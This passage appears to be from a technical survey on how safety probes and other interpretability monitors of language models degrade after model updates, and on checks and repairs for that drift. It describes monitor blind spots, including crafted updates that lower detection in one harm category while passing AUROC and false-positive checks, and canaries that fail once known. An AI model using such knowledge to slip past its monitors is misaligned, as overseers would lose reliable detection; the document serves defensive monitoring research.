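Shire and Kim registered their predictions for the second phase before they had its scores. They tested seven layers for each of the nine updates, which gives 63 cells. The table shows how often each account came within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change. The first row follows from their counts, since 41 of the 63 rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5.

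| Account of the change | All 63 cells | The 22 cells that moved |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 65.1% | 0% |
| Change in the mean only | 73.0% | 40.9% |
| Change in the mean and standard deviation | 90.5% | 77.3% |

The 90.5% figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because most of the cells were easy to predict. On the cells that moved, its accuracy was 77.3%, which is still far better than a shift in the mean alone can achieve. In the first phase, the two-moment model was right for 103 of the 120 cells that moved, compared with 32 for the mean alone. So these updates usually change the spread of the scores as well as their average.

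The model describes the false-positive rate after the fact, because it uses the new scores of the same prompts whose rate it calculates. Anyone who can run it could also count the false alarms directly. The model's success shows that most of the damage is a simple shift and stretch of the scores, which leaves their ranking almost unchanged.

### Probes across the stages of training

Some developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. The usual order is supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, then preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. Testing a probe on each checkpoint can show after which stage it stops fitting.

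For harmful prompts, most of the shift occurs in the first stage of post-training. In Shire and Kim's second phase, supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 2 multiplied the false-positive rate by 5.9, while the four later steps of OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 (a post-trained Llama) each multiplied it by between 0.78 and 1.06. The fine-tuning step also introduced the chat template, which may account for part of the increase. Shire and Kim describe two anonymous 2026 submissions with a similar pattern. In one, updates to an already post-trained model moved a 5% threshold less than updates to the base model did. In the other, most of the gap between frozen and newly trained probes appeared after supervised fine-tuning.

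Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found this pattern for a different property, whether the model is talking to a real user or to an evaluator. At each stage of OLMo 3, they averaged the difference in activations over 16 pairs of prompts that differed in this property. The directions from the supervised fine-tuning, preference training and final reasoning stages had pairwise cosines of at least 0.998. Their cosines with the base model's direction were only 0.72 in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model.

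By the cosine rule, a probe from the supervised stage would keep nearly all of its separation at later stages, while one from the base model would keep 72% or 83%. These figures are predictions, because Heidari and colleagues extracted a new direction at every stage and did not test a frozen one. The cosine rule also doesn't cover thresholds, since scores can shift even when the direction does not rotate.

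Later training stages can also reduce a probe's accuracy. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) followed a version of OLMo 3 7B that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on code. On a task of matching entities to obligations, the accuracy of a probe trained on the base model and then frozen fell from 86.4% to 71.4% over 2,400 training steps. A new probe trained at the end reached 79.2%, recovering about half of the loss. Another analysis in the paper found no clear trend in the accuracy of new probes, so it is unclear how much information the model lost.

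This result suggests that reinforcement learning can move activations enough to affect probes, even though the reinforcement-learning checkpoints that Tsatsos examined had hardly moved from their base models. However, the result comes from one training run and one artificial task.

#### Text tokens and answer tokens

The part of the prompt a probe reads can matter as much as when its model was trained. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes trained on one version then classified the other version's activations. These were either averaged over the text or taken from the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer.

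Laubrock measures the loss in d′, the distance between the two classes in standard deviations. On the text tokens, the average loss was at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last token, it was between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network. For a probe that starts with a d′ of 3 and an AUROC of 0.983, a loss of 0.15 would lower the AUROC to 0.978, while losses of 0.7 and 1.9 would lower it to 0.948 and 0.782.

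The good result on the text tokens is less certain because many of these probes had reached the highest d′ that the test could measure, so it could have missed some losses. The short chat messages were harder to classify and give a better test. On these messages, the largest loss in d′ for any model and layer was 0.16.

Laubrock also swapped activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus while the models judged textbook summaries. From layer 14 of 32 onward, swapping activations at the text tokens had no effect on the models' answers, but swapping them at the tokens after the text transferred much or all of the difference between the versions. Post-training had mainly changed how the models used the text to produce an answer.

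For these probes, Laubrock rescaled each model's activations with that model's own means and standard deviations, an adjustment that a frozen tool lacks. Rescaling removes many of the shifts that Shire and Kim measured, so the experiment shows that the probes' direction still works on the text tokens, but not that a fixed threshold does.

### Why Duan found more damage to AUROC

Duan reports large AUROC drops in 43% to 54% of probes after fine-tuning, while Shire and Kim found none in their 18 cells. The table compares these two study designs with Tsatsos's, which also used public releases.

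| | Duan | Shire and Kim | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | Last token | Average over the prompt | Average over the last eight |
| Layers | Six fixed layers | Best layer on the old model | Best layer on the old model |
| Training prompts per probe | Up to 595 | 3,200 | 375 to 400 |
| Property | Harm, privacy, refusal-compliance and high stakes | Harm | Harm, on XSTest prompts |
| Updates that change training | LoRA and QLoRA | Public releases | Public releases |
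| Change in AUROC | Fall of 0.05 or more in about half of cells | At most 0.006 either way | −0.011 to +0.027 |

**Token averaging** has the best support. In Laubrock's comparison, which uses the same models and texts throughout, probes on the last token lose much more performance than probes on averaged tokens. When Shire and Kim tested the last token, the AUROC change for one update reached −0.048, just short of a big drop, but they also changed the layer and regularisation. Laubrock's last token also follows an explicit question about the property the probe detects, whereas in Duan's experiments the model was about to answer the user's request, not judge it.

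Stronger regularisation may reduce the worst losses. Shire and Kim's probes used strong regularisation, which discourages a probe from relying heavily on a few directions that an update might disturb. With the much weaker default setting, the largest loss of AUROC at any layer in the first phase rose from 0.106 to 0.157. But Tsatsos used that default and found little loss, even with few training prompts, so weak regularisation alone does not necessarily make a probe stale.

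Only two of the 156 combinations of layer and cell in the first phase showed a big drop or an AUROC below 0.70, so choosing the best layer explains little of the performance.

The monitored property explains part of the gap, since privacy probes account for 360 of Duan's 768 big drops. It can't explain the rest, because Duan's harmfulness probes used prompts from WildGuardMix, as many of Shire and Kim's did, and at least half of those probes had a big drop after fine-tuning. Still, the same release can affect two properties differently. Shire and Kim found only a modest rise in false alarms after instruction tuning of Qwen2.5 7B, but they note that Das and Fioretto, who work on privacy guardrails, found lower probe accuracy at most layers after the same update.

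To test whether the kind of update mattered, Shire and Kim trained nine LoRA adapters on the base version of Mistral 7B and kept the same averaged probe. The median change in AUROC was about −0.009, and the worst was −0.047. The median drop was larger than the public releases caused but much smaller than Duan's median drop of 0.037 for LoRA, so LoRA alone doesn't account for the difference.

The training content had a larger effect on the threshold. After 25 steps on general instructions, the false-positive rate was off target by a factor of about 1.6 on average across the layers. After 25 steps on a safety dataset, it was off by a factor of about 10. The error was largest at 25 steps for every dataset. Bakker and Louizos also found large losses after only 32 steps, so a short fine-tune is not necessarily safe.

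Shire and Kim do not explain why their results disagree with Duan's, because the two studies also differ in models, data and amount of training. One plausible cause is the effect suggested earlier for Bakker and Louizos's refusal training, which would most affect a probe on the last token. A test could train two probes with the same prompts, layer and regularisation, one on the last token and one on the average over tokens, and run both on Duan's adapters. If the averaged probe kept its AUROC, the choice of tokens would explain most of the disagreement.

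## Tests of checks for silent failure

Researchers found the failures in the earlier sections by rerunning tools on data with known answers. Operators usually have only some stored prompts, the updated model and unlabelled traffic. As the mathematical analysis showed, no label-free check can certify a probe's accuracy on new inputs. But a check can still be useful if it catches most failures of one kind without too many false alarms.

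### Rescoring stored prompts after an update

After an update, an operator can run stored prompts through the new model and compare the probe's scores with the old ones. Shire and Kim tested several such checks on the 156 combinations of layer and cell in their first phase. They counted a combination as damaged if the probe failed closed or failed open.

The *AUROC rule* needs labelled prompts of both kinds. It raises an alarm when it finds a big drop or an operational failure, as Duan defines them. It flagged only about 2% of the damaged combinations, because most of the damage left the ranking of the scores almost unchanged. The rule would do better on failures like those in Duan's benchmark, where the ranking got worse.

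The *estimated-rate check* needs only the benign prompts that set the threshold T, along with their old scores. It takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these scores before the update (0) and after it (1), and computes

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)],

averaged over five probes. If the scores were Gaussian, G would be the factor by which the false-positive rate changes. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5, the limits for failing closed and failing open. In the earlier example where the mean rises by half a standard deviation and the spread grows by a factor of 1.2, the rate goes from 1.0% to 6.4%, so G is 6.4.

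Shire and Kim compared these alarms with the measured damage on benign prompts that the check had not used. The counts below are averages over 1,000 random splits of the prompts.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged | 94.6 | 8.5 |
| Undamaged | 5.4 | 47.6 |

The check therefore flags 94.6 of 103.1 damaged combinations, or 91.8%, and clears 47.6 of 53.0 undamaged ones, or 89.8%.

Two-thirds of these combinations were damaged, so an alarm was more likely to be correct here than it might be elsewhere. If only a tenth of an operator's updates caused damage and the two percentages stayed the same, half of the alarms would be false, and only 1% of the updates that raised no alarm would be damaging.

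The results also vary between updates. After the instruction tuning of Qwen2.5 7B, the check flagged only about one of three damaged layers. After the update from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, it flagged two of the three undamaged layers. On Shire and Kim's own fine-tunes of Mistral 7B, it flagged 95.9% of the damaged layers and cleared 98.8% of the others. But when they removed evaluation prompts that also appeared in a training set, it cleared only 78.4% of the undamaged layers on the safety fine-tunes, down from 98.7%. They could not explain the drop.

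#### Other label-free comparisons

Other checks on the same benign prompts make different trade-offs.

| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule (also needs harmful prompts) | 1.9% | 100% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 47.9% | more than 89.8% |
| Estimated-rate check | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of prompts at or above T | 93.6% | 88.6% |
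| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The direct count makes no assumption about the distribution's shape, but it depends on only the few highest scores. The estimated-rate check uses all 1,000 scores but assumes that their distribution has a Gaussian tail. In practice the two perform about equally well, so an operator has little reason to prefer the estimated-rate check.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new scores. It responds to changes anywhere in the distribution, including far below the threshold, where most scores lie. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new scores, a gap of about 0.06 is significant at the usual 5% level. A shift of 0.15 standard deviations produces a gap of that size but would raise a 1% false-positive rate only to 1.5%. The test therefore often flags changes that hardly affect the probe's decisions.

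Average thresholded confidence missed more than half of the damage at the limits Shire and Kim used. But it ranked the combinations by damage slightly better than the estimated-rate check did (AUROC 0.965 against 0.952), so it might do as well with a different limit.

Comparing the two models' activations without the probe is less useful. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two sets of activations are, with a maximum of 1. Between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer, but the probe's false-positive rate more than tripled. CKA does not depend on the probe's direction, so it gives no extra weight to shifts along that direction, even when they make the probe less accurate.

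### Canary prompts for separate kinds of harm

The estimated-rate check uses only benign scores, so changes in the scores of harmful prompts don't affect its result. AUROC includes harmful prompts but averages over all of them, which can hide a large loss in one category.

In the earlier Gaussian example, harmful scores lie 3 standard deviations above benign ones and the probe catches 75% of harmful prompts. If weapons questions make up a tenth of the harmful prompts and an update lowers only their scores, by 2 standard deviations, the probe then catches 9% of the weapons questions. Its overall AUROC falls from 0.983 to 0.961, less than half the fall that counts as a big drop, and G stays at exactly 1. Shire and Kim found that a deliberately crafted update can produce this kind of loss without triggering either the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check.

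A *canary* is a labelled harmful prompt that the operator reserves to test for such losses. Shire and Kim reserved 47 to 99 canaries for each of three categories. After an update, they measured how far each category's detection rate at the frozen threshold had fallen, and raised an alarm if the largest fall exceeded a limit.

With the stronger of the two settings for the crafted updates, the canaries flagged all nine that cut detection in a category by at least 10 percentage points. They raised no false alarms in 603 tests on clean updates, but the rule for setting the limit guaranteed this. Shire and Kim designed the canary check after seeing which updates the other checks had missed, so it still needs a test on new updates.

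Canaries are better at revealing a loss than at measuring it. The estimated loss was within a factor of 1.5 of the loss on the larger evaluation set in only five of the nine cases. Such errors are expected with 47 prompts, where a fall of 10 points amounts to about five prompts. Canaries also cover only the categories the operator thought to include, and they lose their value if the people who produce the update know what they are.

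### Predicting which probes will fail

All of these checks require running prompts through the updated model. Duan tried to predict each probe's change in AUROC before that step, so that an operator with many probes could check the riskiest ones first.

The predictor's inputs describe the model, the monitored property, the layer and the kind of update. They also include measurements on the original model, such as the probe's AUROC, the size of its weights and how far apart the classes are relative to their spread. Duan trained standard regression models, including random forests, on the benchmark's results. The baselines were lookup tables that predicted the average change in past cells that had, for example, the same update and layer.

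To test the predictor on unfamiliar cases, Duan trained it with one group of cells left out and then used it to rank the cells in that group. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one.

| Group left out of training | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One monitored property | 0.62 | 0.67 |
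| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The lookup tables do well because much of the damage depends on the property and the kind of update. The learned predictor's gain over them is smallest for a new model, a case where Duan had only two models. The gains may also be slightly too high, because Duan compared the best of sixteen combinations of method and inputs with the best of eight lookup tables.

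Even a moderate correlation can save work. The 30% of cells with the highest predicted risk in Duan's test included up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the sets chosen by the alternatives.

But Duan is right to recommend the predictor for triage and not for certification. A rank correlation shows that the order is roughly right, but it doesn't show how many probes have failed, and it would stay the same if every loss doubled. The average error of the predicted change was about 0.024, half of what counts as a big drop, so the predictor is least useful for probes near the limit. It also doesn't use any information about what the particular update did to the activations, so two safety adapters trained on different data could receive nearly the same prediction even if one did far more damage. Because the predictor estimates changes in AUROC, it can rate a probe as low risk when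 the probe's false-positive rate is about to triple.

### Reconstruction error and active latents

For sparse dictionaries, *At the Edge of Understanding* proposes a label-free check that combines the reconstruction error with the activity of unusual latents in an *energy score*:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σ_i z_i log((1 − p_i)/p_i),

where s is the median squared error on the training data, z_i is the activity of latent i and p_i is the share of training examples on which that latent was active. Rare latents therefore count for more. A latent active on 1% of examples has a weight of 4.6, and one active on 0.1% has a weight of 6.9.

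The researchers tested these signals on a small GPT-2 model they had trained only on simple stories without typos. The model read text letter by letter, so a typo could not change how the text split into tokens. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more latents were active over a story. With typos in half of the words, the mean energy score rose from 527.9 to 568.7.

The score is better suited to comparing large batches of text than to judging one prompt, because individual texts' scores can overlap even when the means differ. With typos in 20% of the words, the scores overlapped substantially with those of clean text. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 80% of the words raised the mean score from 771.8 to 858.9, but the overlap was larger than in the small model, probably because Llama had seen many typos in training.

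Typos in only 5% of the words, a much milder change, cut Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions from 66.7% to 51.0%. An alarm that goes off only on heavily corrupted text would miss a shift of this size.

The number of active latents is fixed in a TopK dictionary and therefore uninformative, so the researchers tested only dictionaries trained with a penalty on latent activity. They didn't test whether the latents' descriptions became less accurate on the corrupted text, so a high score is a reason to check the descriptions but doesn't prove that they are wrong.

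#### Low error, different latents

If reconstruction error on stored text rises sharply after a model update, the dictionary no longer fits. The absence of a rise is harder to interpret, and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified linear dictionary to explain why.

Let the columns of W be perpendicular decoder directions of length 1. The latents are z = Wᵀh and the reconstruction is WWᵀh. If a rotation Q replaces W with W′ = WQ, then

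W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ,

so every reconstruction stays the same, but the latents change to Qᵀz. Suppose one latent had a value of 1 on legal text and another had a value of 0. After a 45° rotation, both could have a value of about 0.71. A classifier that uses both latents loses nothing, but neither latent stands for legal text any more.

The same thing happens to a frozen linear dictionary if the update rotates the activations within the space spanned by the dictionary's directions. Real dictionaries have less freedom when retrained, because a penalty on activity is lower for one latent at 1 (a total of 1) than for two at 0.71 (a total of 1.41). The argument therefore shows only that low error can hide lost meaning.

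Gupte and colleagues then looked for this effect in Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. They trained each model for five generations on text that the previous generation had written, and trained a control for the same number of steps on fresh human text. They applied the original dictionary to every generation, once frozen and once after further training on that generation's activations.

In Pythia, the frozen dictionary's error rose steadily relative to the control, so the error did show that the dictionary was becoming outdated. Further training removed most of the gap in error. Classifiers that used all the latents then did about as well as in the control, but those that used only the one, two or five most informative latents still did worse, so the information was in the dictionary but spread over more latents.

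Gemma showed no lasting loss of this kind after the dictionary was trained further, though two other tests of its latents gave mixed results. Each series of models had only one training run, so the difference could come from the models or from chance. Still, the Pythia result shows that reconstruction error alone is not a sufficient test of a repaired dictionary. An operator who relies on particular latents should also test them on labelled text, or rerun the passages their descriptions were based on.

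### Recomputing a sample of attributions

To check an attribution estimator, the operator runs the slow method on a random sample of recent inputs, using the current model rather than an old surrogate, and compares the resulting scores with the estimator's. This covers shift in both the inputs and the model.

The slow method is noisy too, so part of the disagreement isn't the estimator's fault. An identity that Covert and colleagues derived to explain training on noisy scores also applies here. If the slow method is right on average, then

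average squared disagreement = estimator's true squared error + noise of the slow method.

Running the slow method twice with different random seeds gives its noise, which is half the average squared difference between the runs. Suppose that difference is 0.60, so the noise is 0.30. If the estimator's average squared distance from the first run is 0.50, subtracting the noise leaves a true error of about 0.20. Without this correction, even a perfect estimator would appear to have an error of 0.30.

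A systematic error in the slow method doesn't cancel in this way, but Covert and colleagues' general bound accounts for it. If the slow method's squared bias is 0.01, the true error in this example could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.30. Sampling random feature orders avoids such bias, while KernelSHAP has some, which shrinks with more samples.

A random sample gives the average error but does not identify the bad explanations outside the sample. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) proposes two ways to find them. The first is to train several fast estimators with different random seeds and measure how much their scores vary on each input. The second is to train a network to predict the estimator's error. To keep the fast scores for 80% of inputs, an operator sets a limit at the 80th percentile of the variation or predicted error on stored data. For inputs above the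 limit, the system runs a slower method and blends its scores with the fast ones. In one restaurant review that a classifier had labeled negative, the fast estimator missed the phrase "not amazing", and the blended explanation included it.

These warnings work best for unusual inputs. After a model update, the estimators in the group could agree closely and all be wrong, because they all learned from the old model. The error predictor also learned from the old model, so neither check can replace rerunning the slow method.

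### Monitoring live traffic

Stored prompts can't reveal a change in what users send. To detect one, an operator has to label some of the live traffic and check it repeatedly, which makes a false alarm more likely. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 50 independent weeks is 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92).

*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the software library glide, simulates weekly checks of a chatbot. Each week an automatic judge rates 100 conversations and people review 20 of them. The true rate of false statements stays at 28%, below the alarm limit of 30%. Running a new test each week raises four false alarms over 50 weeks.

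*Anytime-valid* monitoring avoids this by controlling the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, so the operator can check as often as they like. It computes a lower bound on the average error so far, low enough that, with a chosen probability, it stays below the true average at every step. In glide's simulation, an anytime-valid monitor with a permitted false-alarm probability of 30% raised no alarm in the 50 weeks.

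In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) developed this approach for deployed models. They argue that a monitor should respond only to shifts that raise the error. Their method can use labels that arrive late or cover only some of the predictions.

#### Making a few labels go further

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels by adding an automatic judge. In its basic form, their estimate at each step is

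error = judge's error rate on unlabelled items + (true error rate − judge's error rate) on labelled items.

Suppose the judge marks 12% of the unlabelled items as errors. On the labelled items, it marks 10% as errors and people find 15%, so the corrected estimate is 12 + (15 − 10) = 17%. The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. A poor judge makes it noisier, and a weight learned from past data then reduces the judge's influence.

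The monitor raises an alarm when

L_t > U₀ + ε,

where L_t is the lower bound on the average error up to step t, U₀ is an upper bound on the error under normal conditions and ε is the increase the operator will tolerate. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the probabilities that the two bounds fail.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that answered questions, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled items per step. From step 200 they added questions the model could not answer. The average error passed the tolerated limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 using labels alone. On images with increasing noise, the error passed the limit at step 600, and the alarms came at about steps 760 and 800, respectively. A method without labels raised no alarm in that test.

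The judge therefore saves some time, but the delay is still long. Most of these tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would make the delay longer.

Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole history. If a tool's error is 10% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 30%, the running average takes another 334 steps to rise by more than 5 points. After only 100 steps at 10%, it would take 34. In a second glide simulation, where the error rose gradually, the weekly error passed the limit in week 18 and the running average in week 25, but the alarm came in week 38, when the weekly error was already about 55%. Restarting the monitor after every model update would shorten the delay, but each restart would add a new chance of a false alarm. Other methods are designed to detect a change point. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar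 and Ramdas, 2023) shows that the expected delay of one such method is shorter when the change raises the error more.

The rarity of attacks is a bigger problem for a misuse probe. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a random sample of 500 labelled prompts has a 61% chance of containing none. A monitor that relies on such samples can detect a rise in false alarms on ordinary traffic, but it would need far more labels to detect that the probe has begun to miss attacks.

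### The checks compared

| Check | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | Labelled stored prompts, their old AUROC, the new model | Worse ranking of harmful and benign prompts | Score shifts that preserve the ranking, losses in small categories |
| Estimated-rate check or direct count | Stored benign prompts, their old scores, the new model | Most large changes in the false-positive rate after an update | Missed attacks, changes in live traffic |
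| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | The same as the estimated-rate check | Almost any change in benign scores | Missed attacks; also raises many false alarms |
| Similarity of activations (CKA) | Stored prompts, activations from both models | Large overall changes in the activations | Small changes along the probe's direction |
| Canary prompts | Labelled harmful prompts for each category, the new model | Large falls in detection in those categories | Other categories, small falls |
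| Duan's predictor | Results from past updates, measurements on the old model | Which probes are most at risk | Whether a given probe has failed, threshold failures |
| Reconstruction error and active latents | A dictionary and its usual values on familiar text | Large batches of unfamiliar text, a poor fit after an update | Mild shifts, latents that change meaning while the error stays low |
| Recomputed attributions | The slow method, run on the current model for a random sample | The estimator's average error after either kind of shift | Bad explanations outside the sample |
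| Disagreement between estimators | Several trained estimators, a limit set on stored data | Inputs that are difficult for the estimator | Errors that all the estimators share after an update |
| Anytime-valid monitoring | A few random labels from live traffic at each step | A lasting rise in the average error | Brief failures, missed attacks when attacks are rare |

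## Tests of repairs: new thresholds, realignment and portable probes

The right repair depends on how the shift affected the probe. If the scores have only moved or stretched, a new threshold is enough. If the probe now ranks prompts badly, the operator has to change its input or retrain it. The table lists the repairs in order of increasing effort.

| Repair | What it needs | Damage it can undo | Damage it can't undo |
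|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Benign prompts, run through the new model | A shift or stretch of the scores | Worse ranking |
| Realignment | Unlabelled prompts, run through both models | Activations that have moved in a regular way | Failures caused by new kinds of input |
| Refit with few labels | A small labelled sample | Simple changes in how activations relate to the label | Changes that take many examples to learn |
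| Full retraining | A new labelled training set | Any change that leaves the property decodable | Loss of the information itself |

Realignment can't help with pure input shift because the old and new models are the same, so a map between them has nothing to correct.

### Setting a new threshold

To set a new threshold, the operator runs stored benign prompts through the updated model, scores them with the old probe and picks the lowest threshold that at most 1% of them reach. The probe's weights and layer stay the same. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts in each of the nine cells of their first phase, eight of which had failed closed. The average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. With fresh benign prompts from the same source, the range was 0.96 to 1.02.

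The new threshold also removes any extra detections that came with the false alarms. Mistral 7B's base-to-instruct update had raised the probe's detection rate on Aegis 2.0 from 39.6% to 79.1%, but with the new threshold the rate fell to 35.1%, slightly lower than before the update. On WildGuardMix, detection after the same update was 62.6%, down from 71.3%. In the other seven cells, detection ended close to its old rate or above it.

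The probe did not fail open in any of these nine cells, but it did after one second-phase update, from Mistral Instruct v0.1 to v0.2, where the AUROC fell by only 0.004. In the Gaussian model, a drop of that size lowers detection at a 1% false-positive rate by about 4 percentage points, but detection with the frozen threshold fell by 37. A new threshold would probably recover most of the loss, though the tail of the real scores may not be Gaussian.

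A new threshold can't repair the ranking of prompts, because it only moves the cutoff. In an extreme case from *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), small simulated changes to a safety classifier's inputs lowered its AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance level. At that level, a threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts would probably catch few harmful ones. The classifier's average confidence fell by only 14%, so its scores gave little sign of the problem.

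#### Choosing the reference prompts

The new threshold gives the intended false-positive rate only on benign prompts like those used to set it. If the benign prompts in live traffic score half a standard deviation higher than the stored ones, a threshold set to flag 1% of benign prompts flags 3.4% of them. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous 2026 submission that found that resetting the threshold restored the false-positive rate only when the benign inputs came from the population on which the threshold had been validated.

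The reference set must also be free of harmful prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 prompts with harmful ones that had very high scores, the threshold rose above every benign prompt's score and the probe caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. In four of the nine cells, five such prompts lowered detection by at least 10 percentage points. A few high-scoring prompts mislabelled as benign would have the same effect, even without an attacker.

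The new threshold can instead be set from live traffic, which is recent and needs no labels. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps the flagged share of traffic constant. If 2% of prompts reached the old threshold before the update, the new threshold is the score that 2% reach after it. This worked well when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. But when the harmful share rose to 5%, the attacks filled the top of the ranking and raised the threshold, and detection fell to between 20% and 32%. The method would therefore weaken the guardrail during a wave of attacks.

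A related repair keeps the threshold but re-estimates the mean and spread that the probe uses to standardise each activation entry. With equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, as in the probe's training data, the false-positive rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times its target. With 99% benign traffic, it was 5 to 24 times too high. The original mean lay halfway between the two classes. A mean taken from mostly benign prompts lies close to the benign class, so subtracting it makes every prompt look more harmful.

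### Realigning the activations

Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers and a probe reads the first. An update to the model then swaps them, so that (2, 5) becomes (5, 2) and (1, 3) becomes (3, 1), and the probe reads the wrong number. We can find and reverse the swap by comparing the old and new activations of a few prompts, without knowing which prompts are harmful.

Realignment does the same for thousands of dimensions. The operator runs unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a map A that carries the new activations close to the old ones, for example by minimising

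Σ ‖φ_old(x) − A φ_new(x)‖²

over the prompts x. The frozen probe then computes w·(A φ_new(x)) + b. This requires the old model, or activations saved from it.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, of which 111 needed repair. The repairs, in order, were realignment, rescaling the scores, refitting with few labels and full retraining. A repair counted as a success if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC back above 0.70. Realignment succeeded in all 111 cells, so Duan never needed the later repairs, and the experiment doesn't show how well refitting with few labels works.

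The success rule is lenient, but many results were well above its threshold. The privacy probes started with an AUROC of about 0.855, lost 0.13 to 0.15 and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861. The harmfulness probes returned to slightly above their original level. As controls, Duan used random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of activations. Both made the probes much worse, so the recovery depended on matching each prompt's old and new activations.

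Results were more mixed in another anonymous 2026 submission that Shire and Kim describe, which reused probes across the training stages of two open models. Label-free alignment closed much of the gap between the reused probes and newly trained ones, but in some cases it fell short of the new probes or did worse than no repair.

#### Good ranking, wrong false-positive rate

Shire and Kim point out that Duan doesn't specify how to fit the map, so they tried two methods. A *ridge map* can be any linear map plus an offset, with a penalty on large entries. A *Procrustes map* can only rotate or reflect the activations around their mean. They tested both on their two phases of public updates and on their own fine-tunes, with nine cases in each group. They fitted the maps on stored benign prompts and kept the old threshold.

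No probe was stale before or after realignment. The false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cases of every group with the ridge map, and in six, four and three cases across the three groups with the Procrustes map. In six of the nine second-phase updates, the frozen probe's false-positive rate had changed by less than a factor of 1.5, so the ridge map created a problem in those cases where there had hardly been one.

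This is compatible with Duan's result because a map can restore the ranking of the scores without restoring their scale. Least-squares predictions vary less than the values they predict, and a ridge penalty shrinks them further. If the map captures 80% of the variance of the benign scores, their standard deviation falls to √0.8, or 0.89, of its old value. A threshold that used to lie 2.33 standard deviations above the mean now lies 2.60 above it, and the false-positive rate drops from 1% to 0.47%. If the harmful scores shrink towards the same point by the same factor, the AUROC doesn't change.

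Shrinkage may not be the whole explanation. Shire and Kim incorrectly predicted how much each map would shrink the scores, and whether the Procrustes map did better than the ridge map depended on the probe's regularisation.

The two studies also started from different damage. Duan's probes had lost their ranking, which no threshold could repair. Shire and Kim's probes had kept it, so a new threshold was enough. An operator who needs both repairs could do them in order:

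1. Fit the map on unlabelled prompts run through both models.
2. Run a separate set of benign prompts through the new model and the map, and set the threshold on the resulting scores.
3. Measure detection on stored harmful prompts.

The second step needs separate prompts because a map usually fits its training prompts better than new ones. Neither study reports a test of the full sequence.

Realignment has one advantage over a new threshold in that a few harmful prompts in the fitting data affect it less. When Shire and Kim added high-scoring harmful prompts to the data used to fit the map, up to 1% of the total, the false-positive rate changed by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 cells. This is because the map depends on all of the prompts rather than just the few with the highest scores, as the threshold does.

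### Probes that use angles to shared examples

Realignment repairs a probe after an update. Bakker and Louizos instead train the probe on a description of the activations that should change less from one model to another. They choose a fixed set of example texts, called *anchors*, and describe each new text by its angles to them:

r_i(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(a_i) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a_i)‖) ),

where a_i is the i-th anchor and g(x) joins the activations from every layer into one long vector. With 300 anchors, every text becomes a list of 300 angles, however wide or deep the model is. If another model's activations were a rotated copy of the first model's, all the angles would be the same, because rotating two vectors together doesn't change the angle between them. To use the probe on a new model, an operator only has to run the anchors through that model, without labels.

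#### Moving a probe to another model

Bakker and Louizos trained probes on one model, applied them unchanged to another, and reported what fraction of their AUROC above chance they kept. For example, a probe that predicts whether a model will solve a mathematics problem had an AUROC of 0.818 on the model it was trained on and 0.780 after transfer, so it kept 88% (0.280/0.318) of its AUROC above chance.

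| What the probe predicts | Share of above-chance AUROC kept |
|---|---|
| Which answer the model will choose | 99.1% |
| Which answer is correct | 90.7% |
| Whether the model's response is unsafe | 85.0% |
| Whether the model's mathematical solution will be correct | 88.1% |

Ordinary probes transferred between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B performed at chance on the question-answering and unsafe-response tasks, even though the two models' activations have the same number of dimensions.

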